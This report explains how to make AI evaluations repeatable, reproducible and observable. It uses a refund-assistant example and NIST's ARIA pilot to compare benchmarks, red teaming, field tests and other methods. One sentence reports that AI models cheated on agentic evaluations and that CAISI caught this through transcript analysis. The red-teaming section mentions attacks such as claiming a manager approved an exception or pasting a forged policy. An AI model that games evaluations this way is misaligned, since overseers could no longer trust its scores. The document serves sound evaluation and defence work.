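# Reproducibility and Observability of AI Evaluations and the Choice of Evidence-Collection Methods

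## What it means for an AI evaluation to be repeatable, reproducible and observable

An AI evaluation uses a documented method to determine how far an AI system meets stated criteria. Developers evaluate models before releasing them, companies evaluate products before buying them, and government institutes evaluate the most capable models for risks such as help with cyberattacks. The result is often a single number, such as the share of questions the system answered correctly. Most people who rely on that number never saw the evaluation, so they need to know whether somebody could do it again and get a result that agrees (repeatability and reproducibility) and whether anybody can check what happened during it (observability).

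Consistent practices for the validity, transparency and reproducibility of AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced a draft guide in 2026. CAISI evaluates AI models at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, CAISI staff members Keller, Steed and Bergman add that many evaluations lack a precise statement of what they measured.

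### A refund assistant that scores 70%

Suppose an online shop has a chat assistant that answers customers' questions about refunds. The shop's evaluation team writes 200 questions about the refund policy, asks the assistant each one once, and marks 140 answers correct. The team reports a score of 70%.

Each of the 200 questions is an item. One attempt by the assistant at one item is a trial, and one pass through all the items is a run. The team did one run of 200 trials. Five runs would have produced 1,000 trials.

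The assistant uses a language model, a program that produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Suppose the reply so far reads "You can return it within", and the model gives "30" a probability of 0.8 and "14" a probability of 0.2. If the policy allows 30 days, about one in five customers who ask the same question will get the wrong answer. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks unlikely tokens more often. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek, 2026) reports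 that the setting runs from 0 to 2 for both models, with a default of 1.0.

The model runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The shop's scaffold might look up the customer's order, fetch the policy page and paste both into the model's input. After the assistant answers, a grader scores the output. The grader can be a person, a simple program or another language model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that automated evaluations often use a language model as the grader. (The Network's members are nine countries and the European Union.) The transcript is the full record of one trial, including its inputs, outputs and tool actions.

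An engineer at another company that is thinking of buying the assistant wants to get the 70% again. She needs the exact wording of the 200 questions, the model version, the scaffold, the temperature and the policy page as it was on the day of the test. She also needs the grader and its marking rules, which people often forget. If 20 of the answers are borderline, a strict grader and a lenient one can differ by ten percentage points on the same answers.

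With all of that, she could rerun the evaluation, but she would still need the shop's transcripts to see how the original run produced its 70%. The transcripts show the 60 wrong answers and whether the other 140 were marked correctly.

She should not expect exactly 70%, either. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) describe a model's output as a distribution and any single run as one draw from it. They would count a repeat as a success when it recovers the same distribution of results. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* objects that many evaluators still work as if a model were a fixed function from question to answer. A rerun that gives 68% may be consistent with 70%, depending on how much the score varies between runs.

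### The metrologists' definitions

Metrology, the science of measurement, had standard terms for repeatability and reproducibility long before language models existed. The definitions here come from the third edition of the field's standard dictionary, the International Vocabulary of Metrology, published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2012). The Slovenian standards institute released a draft under the same title in February 2026 (SIST, *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, 2026).

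In the vocabulary, a measurement procedure is a detailed description of a measurement, including any calculation that leads to the result. It usually has enough detail for an operator to perform the measurement. AI evaluators use a similar term, "evaluation protocol". For the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, this covers the choice of items, the prompt format, how the model is queried and the scoring. "We asked it 200 questions about refunds" is too vague to be a procedure in this sense, because two competent people could follow it and do quite different things.

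Precision is how closely results agree when people repeat a measurement on the same or similar objects under specified conditions. Repeatability and reproducibility are both kinds of precision, and they differ only in the conditions:

- Under repeatability conditions, the same operators use the same procedure and the same measuring system in the same place, over a short time. The shop's team runs its 200 questions again that afternoon.
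- Under reproducibility conditions, the places, operators and measuring systems differ. The buyer's engineer runs the evaluation at her own company with her own equipment. A note in the vocabulary allows even the procedure to differ.

The vocabulary places intermediate precision between repeatability and reproducibility. The procedure and place stay the same, but the measurements are repeated over a longer period and other conditions may change. The shop's team would measure this by rerunning the questions every month for a year with changing staff.

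Under these definitions, reproducibility is a matter of degree. Metrologists usually express it as a number, such as a standard deviation, so "the evaluation is reproducible" is imprecise. The number is also of little use without a list of which conditions changed and which stayed the same, which JCGM asks for wherever practical. If the buyer's engineer gets 62%, she would check that list first.

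In the refund evaluation, the assistant is the object being measured, and the questions, the software that submits them and the grader make up the measuring system. If the model's supplier replaces the model between two runs and the score drops to 62%, the procedure may still be fine, because the second team measured a different object.

### Other people's definitions

Computer scientists borrowed the terms "repeatability" and "reproducibility" from metrology and added "replicability". The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the field's main professional society, awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed. In *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), ACM reasons that the result of a computing experiment is also a measurement, "albeit one of a virtual object". Repeatability again means that the same team gets the same result with the same set-up. In ACM's current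 usage, a different team reproduces a result if it uses the original team's code and data, and replicates the result if it develops everything independently.

ACM swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" in 2020. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that the US National Information Standards Organization advised the change, to match the rest of science. Readers of earlier computing papers need to check which definitions a paper uses. Neither version of ACM's scheme matches metrology exactly, because a metrologist would call both cases reproducibility.

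Commercial language models fit the scheme badly. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) describes an attempt to repeat software engineering studies that had used such models. The researchers adopted ACM's definitions but found that their work met neither. The models had changed since the original studies, so the set-up was no longer the same, but the researchers used the original materials, so the work was not independent.

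Other researchers define these terms to suit their own problem. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera write for political scientists who use language models to label texts. In that work, the model is the measuring instrument and the texts are the objects being measured, so their definitions depend on whether the model or the data stays the same. They also use "robustness" to mean similar findings from the same data with a different model or prompt.

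Dalla Pria and colleagues asked two chatbots 15 questions about bird flu. They defined repeatability as agreement between 30 answers to the same wording, and reproducibility as agreement across five rewordings. For GPT-5, reproducibility was significantly higher than repeatability. A metrologist would find that odd, since changing more conditions should not bring results closer together. The likely explanation is that the researchers averaged the 30 answers to each rewording before comparing the rewordings, which removed most of the variation between answers. The two scores are therefore not comparable, and the finding does not show that rewording a question makes GPT-5 more consistent.

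| Source | Repeatability | Reproducibility | Replicability |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCGM | Same team, procedure, system and place, short time | Different teams, places and systems; the procedure may differ | – |
| ACM, since 2020 | Same team, same set-up | Different team, same set-up | Different team, independent set-up |
| Timoneda and Vallejo Vera | – | Same model, new data | Same data, code and model |
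| Dalla Pria and colleagues | Same question, same wording | Same question, reworded | – |

From here on, this report uses "repeatability" and "reproducibility" in their metrological senses. Repeatability is agreement between results when the same team repeats the same procedure under the same conditions within a short time. Reproducibility is agreement between results when conditions change, especially when another team carries out the procedure. This definition covers both of ACM's cases, so the report doesn't need the separate term "replicability".

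### Evaluation, testing, verification and validation

Under NIST's definitions, not every evaluation has to be repeatable. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) sets out how testing, evaluation, verification and validation (together, TEVV) relate to each other. The document outlines a possible international standard, and its definitions are provisional. In August 2026, NIST still listed it as a draft outline and invited comments on the meaning of the same four words in a separate draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

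Evaluation, the broadest term in the outline, means using a "defined, clear and documented methodology" to determine, in numbers or in words, whether or how far something meets a set of criteria. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals. Verifying a system means checking it against the specification that its developers worked from. Validating it means checking whether it meets the needs of its intended use, which requires knowing who will use it and for what. Suppose the shop ordered an assistant that quotes the current policy in English, and the supplier delivered exactly that. The assistant would pass verification, but it would fail validation if half the shop's customers wrote in Spanish.

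Testing is one of many ways to evaluate. It determines one or more measurable characteristics by a strictly specified procedure, which must be repeatable by definition, a requirement that does not apply to evaluation in general. Asking the assistant 200 fixed questions and counting the right answers is testing. Interviewing 20 customers about their refunds is evaluation but not testing, because nobody can interview the same people again as if for the first time.

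The distinction matters because there are many evidence-collection methods, or ways of obtaining data about a system. They include benchmarks (fixed sets of items with a scoring rule), red teaming (in which people try to make the system misbehave), field tests, interviews and the study of usage logs. Interviews are worth keeping even though a second round would go differently. NIST's definition still doesn't allow interviewers to improvise, because they have to document what they did, and elsewhere in the outline NIST asks organisations to make their evaluation processes repeatable.

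### A reliable evaluation can be invalid

An evaluation is reliable if it gives consistent results when repeated, and valid if it measures what it is claimed to measure. It can easily be reliable without being valid.

Suppose the shop's grader is a short program that looks for the correct number of days in each answer. A customer asks about a jacket from the sale, and the assistant replies that returns are possible within 30 days but that sale items do not qualify. The policy makes no exception for sale items, so the customer loses her refund, but the grader marks the reply right because it contains "30 days". The team repeats the run four times and gets 70%, 71%, 70% and 69%. The buyer's engineer uses the same grader and gets 70%. Somebody then reads the 140 "correct" answers from the first run and finds that 40 would have misled the customer, so the assistant handled only 100 of the 200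 questions properly, or 50%.

More runs would never have exposed this, because part of the error in a measurement can stay constant from one repeat to the next. JCGM calls this part systematic error. The repeats agree because they all contain the same error. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also warn that a measure can be perfectly stable and still biased.

The example fails on construct validity, which is whether a procedure measures the concept it is supposed to measure. Keller and colleagues describe a real case of this, in which people claim that a model is good at mathematical reasoning when the benchmark measured its accuracy on maths problems. NIST gives another, in which an organisation wants to assess the security of an AI system but examines only the model. Even if it works carefully, its findings leave out the surrounding infrastructure, where an attacker might well get in.

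NIST points out that a narrower concept is usually easier to score consistently but leaves more out, so reliability can go up while validity goes down. The day-counting grader is an extreme case. Human experts who judged each answer as a whole would come closer to measuring what the shop cares about, but they would disagree with each other more often than two copies of the program would.

External validity is whether a test's results carry over to real use. The shop's staff wrote the 200 questions in tidy sentences, but customers do not write like that. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Listing these separately makes sense because evidence for one is not evidence for another.

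### Two senses of observability

Observability has no settled meaning in AI evaluation. Sometimes people mean that the procedure is observable: the evaluators left a record, and someone entitled to check can inspect it. At other times they mean that the characteristic is observable: the thing they want to know about shows itself in something they can record. (In control theory, a system is observable if an engineer can work out its internal state from its outputs over time.)

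To make a procedure observable, evaluators have to keep evidence and let somebody look at it. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) presents an index of AI providers' practices that gives credit only for practices that leave public, auditable traces. Providers have to show the primary document rather than a claim about it. Requiring an evaluation's evidence to be public is often too much to ask, because transcripts may contain customers' details, and giving an auditor access would be enough.

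In *The AI Evaluability Gap*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and report the same 94% accuracy. One hospital introduced the model in a randomised rollout, logs every case in which a doctor overrules it, and keeps an audit trail. The other has only the accuracy figure. In their view, only the first hospital can defend its decision to use the model. Some of its advantage comes from the randomised rollout, which is a matter of study design more than of records. But the advantage from the log of overruled cases is entirely one of observability, and the second hospital cannot create such a log for cases it has already treated.

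Even a score that anyone can reproduce may be unobservable. Suppose the supplier of the refund assistant puts a button on its website that runs the 200 questions and displays the score. The buyer's engineer presses it and gets 70%, and a journalist in another country gets 71%. The score is similar across operators and places, though every run uses the supplier's own measuring system. In 50 of the 140 successes in the engineer's run, the assistant only offered to pass the customer on to a colleague, and the grader counted that as correct. Nobody outside the supplier can discover this by rerunning the test, because the supplier doesn't share the questions or the transcripts.

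CAISI has described how AI models can cheat on agentic evaluations, in which a model carries out a task with tools, and how its staff found the cheating with software that analyses transcripts. Those trials would have counted as successes if staff had looked only at the scores.

Two runs can also reach the same outcome by chance, especially when few outcomes are possible. Suppose the assistant decides refund claims itself and can only approve or refuse. If it approves a particular claim with probability *p*, two runs reach the same decision with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never less than one half. Even an assistant that tossed a coin would reach the same decision in two runs half the time. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) therefore scores agreement between outcomes separately from agreement between the process traces behind them. It proves that the outcome score cannot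 fall below one divided by the number of permitted actions, while agreement between exact traces can fall to zero. It also distinguishes whether the system is stable today from whether a rerun today recreates a past decision. The second matters to a customer who disputes a refusal from last March. If the model has changed since then, the record from March may be the only evidence left.

Even a complete record is no help if the characteristic being evaluated does not appear in it. *Validity*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, treats the concepts behind evaluations as latent variables, which researchers cannot observe directly and know only through the measures they give rise to. How much of a problem this is depends on the claim. Anyone with the refund policy can check from the transcript whether an answer matches it. The shop would have to ask the customer whether she was satisfied, because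 the transcript does not show that. It is harder still to establish whether the assistant "understands" the policy. The team could only infer this from answers to many varied questions, including some that the assistant could not get right by copying a sentence from the policy page.

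## Choosing a method of collecting evidence

The online shop evaluated its refund assistant with a benchmark of 200 fixed questions. A benchmark is suitable for testing whether the assistant states the refund policy correctly, but not whether it saves customers trouble, because no customers took part. Evaluators who choose a method before deciding which claim to test can end up with a very repeatable result that has little to do with what they wanted to know.

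*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) offers a rough way to match claims to methods by sorting the effects of AI by their distance from the system's output. First-order effects are the outputs, such as a right or wrong answer. Second-order effects are the longer-term results of people using the system, and third-order effects are wider changes in society. Benchmarks measure only first-order effects. To learn about the others, evaluators generally have to observe people, which costs more and is harder to repeat.

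| Method | What it observes | What others can repeat | Main costs | Claims it can support | Claims it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark | Answers to fixed items | The whole run, while the model remains available | Writing the items and grader; each run is cheap | How often the system gets these items right | What happens when people use the system |
| Agent tasks in a sandbox | Actions and end results in a simulated environment | The whole run, given the environment and scaffold | Building the environment; computing time | Whether this model and scaffold can complete these tasks | Success in a live environment that behaves differently |
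| Red teaming | What attackers can make the system do | Attacks that worked; the search for them only loosely | Skilled people's time | A weakness exists | No weakness exists |
| Field test | People using the system for realistic purposes | The protocol, with new people | Recruitment, consent, weeks of waiting | How the system serves people like these | Rare failures; cause and effect, without a comparison group |
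| Uplift study | People's results with and without AI | The protocol, with new people | Several groups of participants; expert marking | How much AI changed results on these tasks | The effect of a newer model, or on other people |
| Interviews and surveys | What people report | The questions, but not a first reaction | Staff time; people who do not reply | What people need and how they see the system | Whether their accounts are accurate |
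| Usage logs | What users and the system did | The analysis, but not the period it covers | Storage, privacy protection, labelling | What happened and how often | Why it happened |
| Open-world evaluation | A few attempts at a long task in the real world | The general plan; the world will have changed | Many expert hours per attempt | A capability exists | A success rate or a ranking |

### Benchmarks and agent tasks

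*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) attributes the popularity of benchmarks to metrics that are standardised, scalable and reproducible across models, teams and time. CAISI considers automated benchmarks particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), CAISI's draft guide describes them as most effective for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time. For example, questions about a shop's written refund policy meet all three conditions as long as the policy stays the same. Benchmarks work less well when the quality of an answer is subjective or when a person takes part in the task.

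Even on suitable tasks, a benchmark score can support two different claims. A NIST publication on statistical models separates benchmark accuracy, the score on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, the expected score across a wider population of similar questions. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the two can differ and need different calculations. The shop's 70% is a benchmark accuracy. A claim about refund questions in general also depends on how the shop chose its 200 questions. If staff wrote whatever came to mind, they probably left out the unusual cases that customers bring.

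Benchmarks also become less informative over time. If a model saw the test items during training, a high score partly reflects memory. Once most models score near 100%, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that evaluates models on data it keeps secret from their developers (MeriTalk, *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*). Secrecy protects validity but makes the evaluation less observable, because outsiders cannot check the quality of the questions.

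Suppose the assistant can issue refunds as well as discuss them. The shop could test this in a sandbox, a closed environment where the assistant's actions have no outside effects. Engineers would copy the order system, fill it with invented customers and let the assistant handle their requests. A program would then check whether the right refunds appeared in the copied database. This check provides better evidence than the assistant's statement that it has issued a refund.

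Such tasks raise extra questions about scaffold design and sandbox configuration, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026). A failure might come from the model, from a scaffold that cut off a long policy page, or from a simulated payment system that returned the wrong error code. The score therefore reflects the model, scaffold and sandbox together. It applies to the live shop only as far as the sandbox behaves like it, and a sandbox whose payment system never times out cannot show what the assistant does when a payment hangs.

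### Red teaming

A red team looks for failures on purpose. Its members might tell the refund assistant that a manager has already approved an exception, or paste a forged policy into the chat. One success shows that the weakness exists, and another team can usually confirm it by sending the same messages several times.

The search itself is much harder to repeat, because two red teams bring different ideas and the second may have read about the first team's tricks. If 30 attacks fail, the shop has learned something about those 30 attacks but rather little about the next person's idea. A red team's success rate also doesn't measure how often ordinary customers will run into trouble, since the attackers were trying to cause it. Teams that automate their attacks can repeat them exactly, but the result is close to a benchmark and likewise misses anything its designers did not think of.

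Schwartz and colleagues suggest following red teaming with field testing. The red team finds ways the system can fail, and the field test shows how often those failures occur in regular use.

### Methods that observe people

In a field test, people use the system for realistic purposes and evaluators record what happens. NIST says its field tests should reveal what content testers encountered, whether the interaction helped or harmed them, how often, and for whom. A benchmark cannot provide this information because its designers choose the system's inputs in advance.

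A field test requires more than giving users a product. Ho and colleagues describe a leading law firm whose lawyers piloted an AI assistant for more than a year, apparently without rigorous measures linking it to productivity. After such a pilot, the firm knows whether its lawyers like the tool. To find out whether they work better with it, the firm would have had to decide beforehand what to record and compare the results with work done without the tool.

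Uplift studies include that comparison. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and give both groups the same tasks. Uplift is the average result with AI minus the average result without it. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, for instance by being better with computers.

The comparison group determines what a study can show. In a 2023 RAND study of planning for biological attacks, summarised by Ho and colleagues, one group had help from a language model and the other had only the internet. The model did not make the plans more viable. If the comparison group had worked without the internet, the researchers could have credited the model with help that a search engine also provides. The result applies to models from 2023, so a claim about any current model needs a new study.

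Comparing people with and without AI is sometimes not enough. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has asked for an evaluation system that compares people alone, AI alone and teams of both. Suppose people get 60% of cases right alone and 80% with AI, while the AI alone gets 85%. A study without the AI-alone group would find an uplift of 20 percentage points but would not show that people were overruling some of the AI's correct answers.

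Interviews and surveys can reveal what a transcript doesn't show, such as whether a customer trusted the answer. They are also useful before anyone writes a benchmark. NIST gives the example of interviewing users to learn their needs and then benchmarking the system against those needs. In the same document, NIST warns that careless interviewing can introduce more subjectivity. People also misremember, and a customer may report that the assistant was accurate because she never learned it was wrong.

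Usage logs record what people did rather than what they remember doing. They cover every user, and the shop already collects them. Another analyst can repeat the analysis on the same stored logs but cannot recreate the events they record. Logs also show little about why people acted as they did. If a third of refund conversations end after the assistant's first reply, those customers may have got what they needed or given up. To find out, the shop would have to check whether they later telephoned, or ask them.

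### Open-world evaluations

In the newest method on the list, evaluators give an AI agent a long, messy task in the real world and closely study a small number of attempts. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) calls these open-world evaluations and argues that benchmark scores can be too high or too low. Benchmark designers favour tasks they can specify precisely and grade automatically, which are also the tasks developers can most easily optimise for, so scores may overstate what a system can do in practice. But benchmarks also run on small budgets and short time limits, so they may miss what an agent could do with a larger budget and more time.

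In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, researchers describe their first experiment, in which they asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They point out that many benchmarks test whether agents can write code, while publishing an app takes many further steps, such as signing it. The agent succeeded with one manual intervention, which the researchers judged avoidable. They interpreted the result as an early warning of a capability that may soon be widespread.

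One success is strong evidence that an agent can do the task, but almost no evidence of how often it would succeed, since even an agent with a 5% success rate has a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding on its first attempt. Repeating the experiment would help less than repeating a benchmark, because Apple may change its rules between attempts and a second app may meet a different reviewer. Much therefore depends on the researchers' account of what the agent did and where people intervened. The method suits claims that something is now possible, and policymakers who prefer early warning to precise estimates.

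### NIST's ARIA pilot

Evaluators seldom apply several methods to the same system, so they rarely learn whether the methods agree. NIST did so in a pilot of its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, ARIA 0.1. Each application attempted one or more of three scenarios, which stood in for more serious risks:

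- In TV Spoilers, the application discussed a series without giving away the plot. Spoilers stood in for privileged content, such as personal data or dangerous information.
- In Meal Planner, it suggested meals that fitted the user's diet and preferences. This represented the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias.
- In Pathfinder, it helped to plan a trip. The risk here was false information stated with confidence.

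Every scenario had guardrails that specified which content the application could give the user and which it had to withhold. An application could violate them by releasing forbidden content or by withholding permitted content, so one that refused every question would also fail.

NIST tested the applications in three ways. In model testing, usually a single engineer ran scripted prompts. The NIST (2025) report includes all 16 prompts: three for TV Spoilers, eight for Meal Planner and five for Pathfinder. In the Meal Planner script, the tester asks how to make hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, then asks again for a vegetarian, for under $50 and for a patient with coeliac disease. In red teaming, people tried to break the guardrails, for example by getting the application to recommend an allergenic ingredient or a drive from San Diego to Honolulu. In field testing, people first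 chatted about a topic of their choice, then used the application in each scenario until they felt they had what they needed.

Fifty-one red teamers and 19 field testers filled in questionnaires afterwards. Seven annotators also read 508 dialogues and made 1,582 annotations. In 111 of the 964 annotations in the risk category, the annotator could not determine whether the application had violated a guardrail.

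#### Combining the results in a tree

To combine this material, the team used measurement trees, which Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, introduced. The leaves of a tree are individual data points. Every node above them summarises the nodes directly below it with a function that the designers choose:

value of a node = *F*(values of its children)

Four data points, 1, 3, 2 and 2, can be grouped in a tree as (1, 3) and (2, 2). If *F* is the mean, both groups and the top node have the value 2. If *F* is the maximum, the groups have the values 3 and 2, and the top node has the value 3. Because the same data can produce different top values, readers need to know the functions to interpret the top number. Unlike an ordinary average, a tree also shows the values from which the top number was calculated.

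Greenberg and colleagues also define one tree as ranking below another when both have the same shape and functions and every node in the first is less than or equal to the matching node in the second. Often neither tree ranks below the other. This happens, for example, if one assistant does better with red teamers and another does better with ordinary users. Leaving the two assistants unranked seems right when the evaluators have not decided which matters more.

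In ARIA's version, the Contextual Robustness Index, the team converted every answer and annotation to a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk. They averaged the answers to each question, then averaged across questions to get one score for annotators and one for users, using medians instead of means in parts of the field testing. The mean of those two scores was the score for each way of testing, except model testing, which had no users and so used only the annotators' score. The score at the top node was the highest of the three testing scores.

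NIST published the results for three pairs of application and task:

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

#### Where the methods disagreed

A different method produced the highest risk score for each application. Application B would have looked fairly safe if NIST had run only model testing, and application C would have looked fairly safe if NIST had run only field testing.

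The three methods used partly different questions, which might explain some of the disagreement between their results. But even on the annotators' question about basic functionality, which was the same in all three, C scored 9.00 in model testing, 3.15 in red teaming and 1.88 in field testing. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the gap between C's model testing results and its users' opinions. Users may have missed problems that annotators caught, the model may struggle with single scripted prompts, or the prompts may poorly represent how people plan meals. The first would be a weakness of the field test and the third a weakness of the benchmark, but the pilot cannot distinguish between these explanations.

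For Application B, users and annotators disagreed within a single method, field testing. Users' answers about whether the application had revealed spoilers converted to a risk of 0.0, while annotators' judgements of guardrail violations gave a risk of 3.26. One explanation is that users who hadn't seen the series may not have recognised spoilers. Another is that annotators also counted cases where the application withheld permitted information, which would fit the users' lukewarm ratings for helpfulness and completeness.

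Some of the agreement is suspicious. In field testing, annotators' scores for superfluous information were 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 for three applications doing different tasks. In red teaming, all three scored exactly 4.69. The applications may produce similar amounts of superfluous information, but figures this close look more like a product of how the team pooled or scaled the annotations. Greenberg and colleagues list more consistent scaling among the improvements to make.

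Taking the highest of the three methods' scores as the overall score is cautious, because a danger that one method exposed still counts even if the other two missed it. Using the mean instead would lower C's overall score from 6.30 to 4.16. However, the maximum also carries errors into the overall score, because the noisiest of the three scores is the most likely to be the highest. C's overall score comes entirely from model testing, and Greenberg and colleagues note that the high scores there are based on small samples.

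The pilot's results do not include measurement uncertainty, and NIST warns readers not to compare the applications with each other because each did a different task. The team also did not decide which questions counted as evidence of validity until testing had finished. In future, NIST plans to decide this during the design stage, explore weighting some questions more heavily, and find ways of carrying uncertainty up the tree. Formal validation of the index is still to come. In September 2026, NIST followed the pilot with a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations.

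### How far to narrow the concept

Choosing a method also means deciding how narrowly to define what it measures. A narrow definition can make scores more consistent but still leave out what matters, as the day-counting grader showed.

NIST gives the example of user satisfaction, which an evaluator can either split into metrics that a program can compute or ask people to judge as a whole. For the refund assistant, the metrics might be the time to the first reply, the share of conversations that end without a member of staff, and the share of customers who don't return within a week. All three give consistent results and are inexpensive to compute, but an assistant that drives customers away would also score well on them.

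Surveying customers avoids that mistake but has other problems. Few may respond, and angry customers may be more likely to. A customer whom the assistant correctly refused a refund may give it one star, so the survey partly measures the refund policy. NIST accepts that not breaking a concept into parts can raise costs and reduce precision, reliability and even validity, so the survey isn't automatically the more valid choice.

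In ARIA's questionnaire, field testers rated both their overall satisfaction and parts of it, which provides a small real test of splitting a concept into parts. On the risk scale, where lower is better, application A scored 3.33 for accuracy and 1.67 for satisfaction, while application B scored 1.67 for accuracy and 5.00 for satisfaction. An evaluator who used perceived accuracy as a stand-in for satisfaction would have wrongly expected B's users to be more satisfied. Helpfulness, however, had the same score as satisfaction for all three applications. With 19 testers and three applications, this is only a hint, but it suggests that splitting a concept can work if evaluators pick the right parts, and they have to ask about the whole at least once to find out which parts those are.

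Reliability and validity can conflict, but low reliability also limits validity. In classical test theory, the statistics behind exams and questionnaires, reliability is the share of the variation in scores that does not come from random error. The correlation between a measure and the thing it should track cannot exceed the square root of that share. For example, a one-question satisfaction survey with a reliability of 0.49 can have a correlation of at most 0.7 with real satisfaction. An automatic metric with a reliability of 0.98 has a limit of 0.99, but its actual correlation might be 0.3 if it mostly reflects the speed of replies.

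The survey's ceiling is also easier to raise than the metric's actual correlation. If the shop asks four equally good questions and averages the answers, reliability rises to about 0.79 and the ceiling to about 0.89. More runs of the automatic metric would only measure reply speed more precisely. For a concept like satisfaction, it usually makes sense to start with the broad measure and spend money on making it more reliable. A narrower measure is better when the claim is narrow, such as a claim about the number of days in a refund policy.

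### A selection procedure

NIST's documents for ARIA explicitly avoid recommending NIST's choice of a best technique for any given purpose, and the standards that guide selection mostly describe how to reason about it. *PREP-Eval*, a step-by-step protocol, puts the planning first. In *PREP-Eval v1.0*, evaluators set success criteria and take stock of their resources and constraints before they survey the available methods, and they have to justify the one they select. The following procedure has the same order, with more attention to the claim:

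1. Write down the claim in one sentence. Name the system, the people or tasks it covers and any comparison, such as "better than our staff".
2. Write down the intended use: who will make which decision with the result, and what happens if the result is wrong.
3. Name an observable sign, something that a person or program could record and that would look different if the claim were false.
4. Set the required precision. Some decisions need only a yes or no, while others need a rate to within a few points.
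5. List the constraints, including money, time, skills, privacy and access.
6. Choose the cheapest method that can show the sign with the required precision. If no single method can, combine several or make the claim narrower.

Constraints come late in the choice of method so that they don't change the claim unnoticed. A shop that cannot afford a field test should stop making claims about customers' experience rather than support them with a benchmark. Contracts can also impose constraints. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that nearly signed a licence forbidding any "test or review" of the AI system it was buying. Last-minute negotiations removed the clause, which would have left the school with few methods to choose from.

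### Two claims about the refund assistant

The shop's first claim is that the assistant states the current refund policy correctly in at least 85% of the situations the policy covers. The manager will use the result to decide whether the assistant is ready for customers. The observable sign is an answer that matches the written policy, including its exceptions. Anyone with the policy can check this, and the result doesn't depend on how customers react.

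That favors a benchmark. The shop should draw questions from every clause of the policy, not just from what staff think of, and a person should check the grader's marks on a sample of answers. If the assistant's true rate is 90%, scores on 200 independent questions will mostly fall between about 86% and 94%, which is just precise enough. A field test would be a worse choice even if it were free, because two weeks of real conversations might include 100 questions about late parcels and none about gift cards, leaving much of the policy untested.

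The second claim is that the assistant can settle refunds for evening customers as well as staff can. The manager wants to stop staffing the evening chat. Unlike a wrong answer to a benchmark question, a wrong refund decision would then leave customers without their money and with nobody to complain to until morning.

The sign for this claim has to come from customers. One possible sign is that, within seven days, everyone entitled to a refund has received it, everyone else has received a correct explanation, and nobody has needed to contact the shop again. No set of prewritten questions can produce this sign, because it depends on what customers type, whether they understand the reply and what they do next. A sandbox with simulated customers would be cheaper, but the shop would have to assume that they misread replies, lose patience and give up as real ones do.

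So the shop needs a field test, and because the claim compares the assistant with staff, the test should assign customers at random, as uplift studies do. For several weeks, software sends half of the evening's customers to the assistant and half to staff, who also help anyone the assistant fails. The shop records how many customers needed that help and counts them as failures, because they wouldn't have had it under the manager's plan. If around 80% of customers succeed and each group has 1,000 people, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.5 percentage points. That would be precise enough if the manager can tolerate a drop of five points and the two groups do about equally well.

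Usage logs can supply most of the data, and a short survey can find customers who gave up without saying so. The shop should still run the benchmark first. An assistant that gets a third of the policy wrong should not be field tested, and the benchmark can reveal those errors in an afternoon without any customer losing a refund.

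## What standards say about the choice of method

The online shop reasoned from its two claims about the refund assistant to choose a benchmark for one and a field test for the other. People drafting standards for AI evaluation could do some of that reasoning in advance for every organisation. They disagree about how much of it to do, and most of their work is still in draft. By contrast, laboratories that test drinking water, steel and toys have worked under a finished standard for decades.

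### The rules for testing laboratories

That standard is ISO/IEC 17025, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). To be accredited, a laboratory must satisfy assessors that it complies. Clause 7.2 covers what the laboratory must do with whatever method it uses, but the standard does not prescribe methods for particular tests, such as measuring lead in water. The Standards Council of Canada (2021) explains that the laboratory selects an appropriate method and then verifies or validates it, depending on the method's category.

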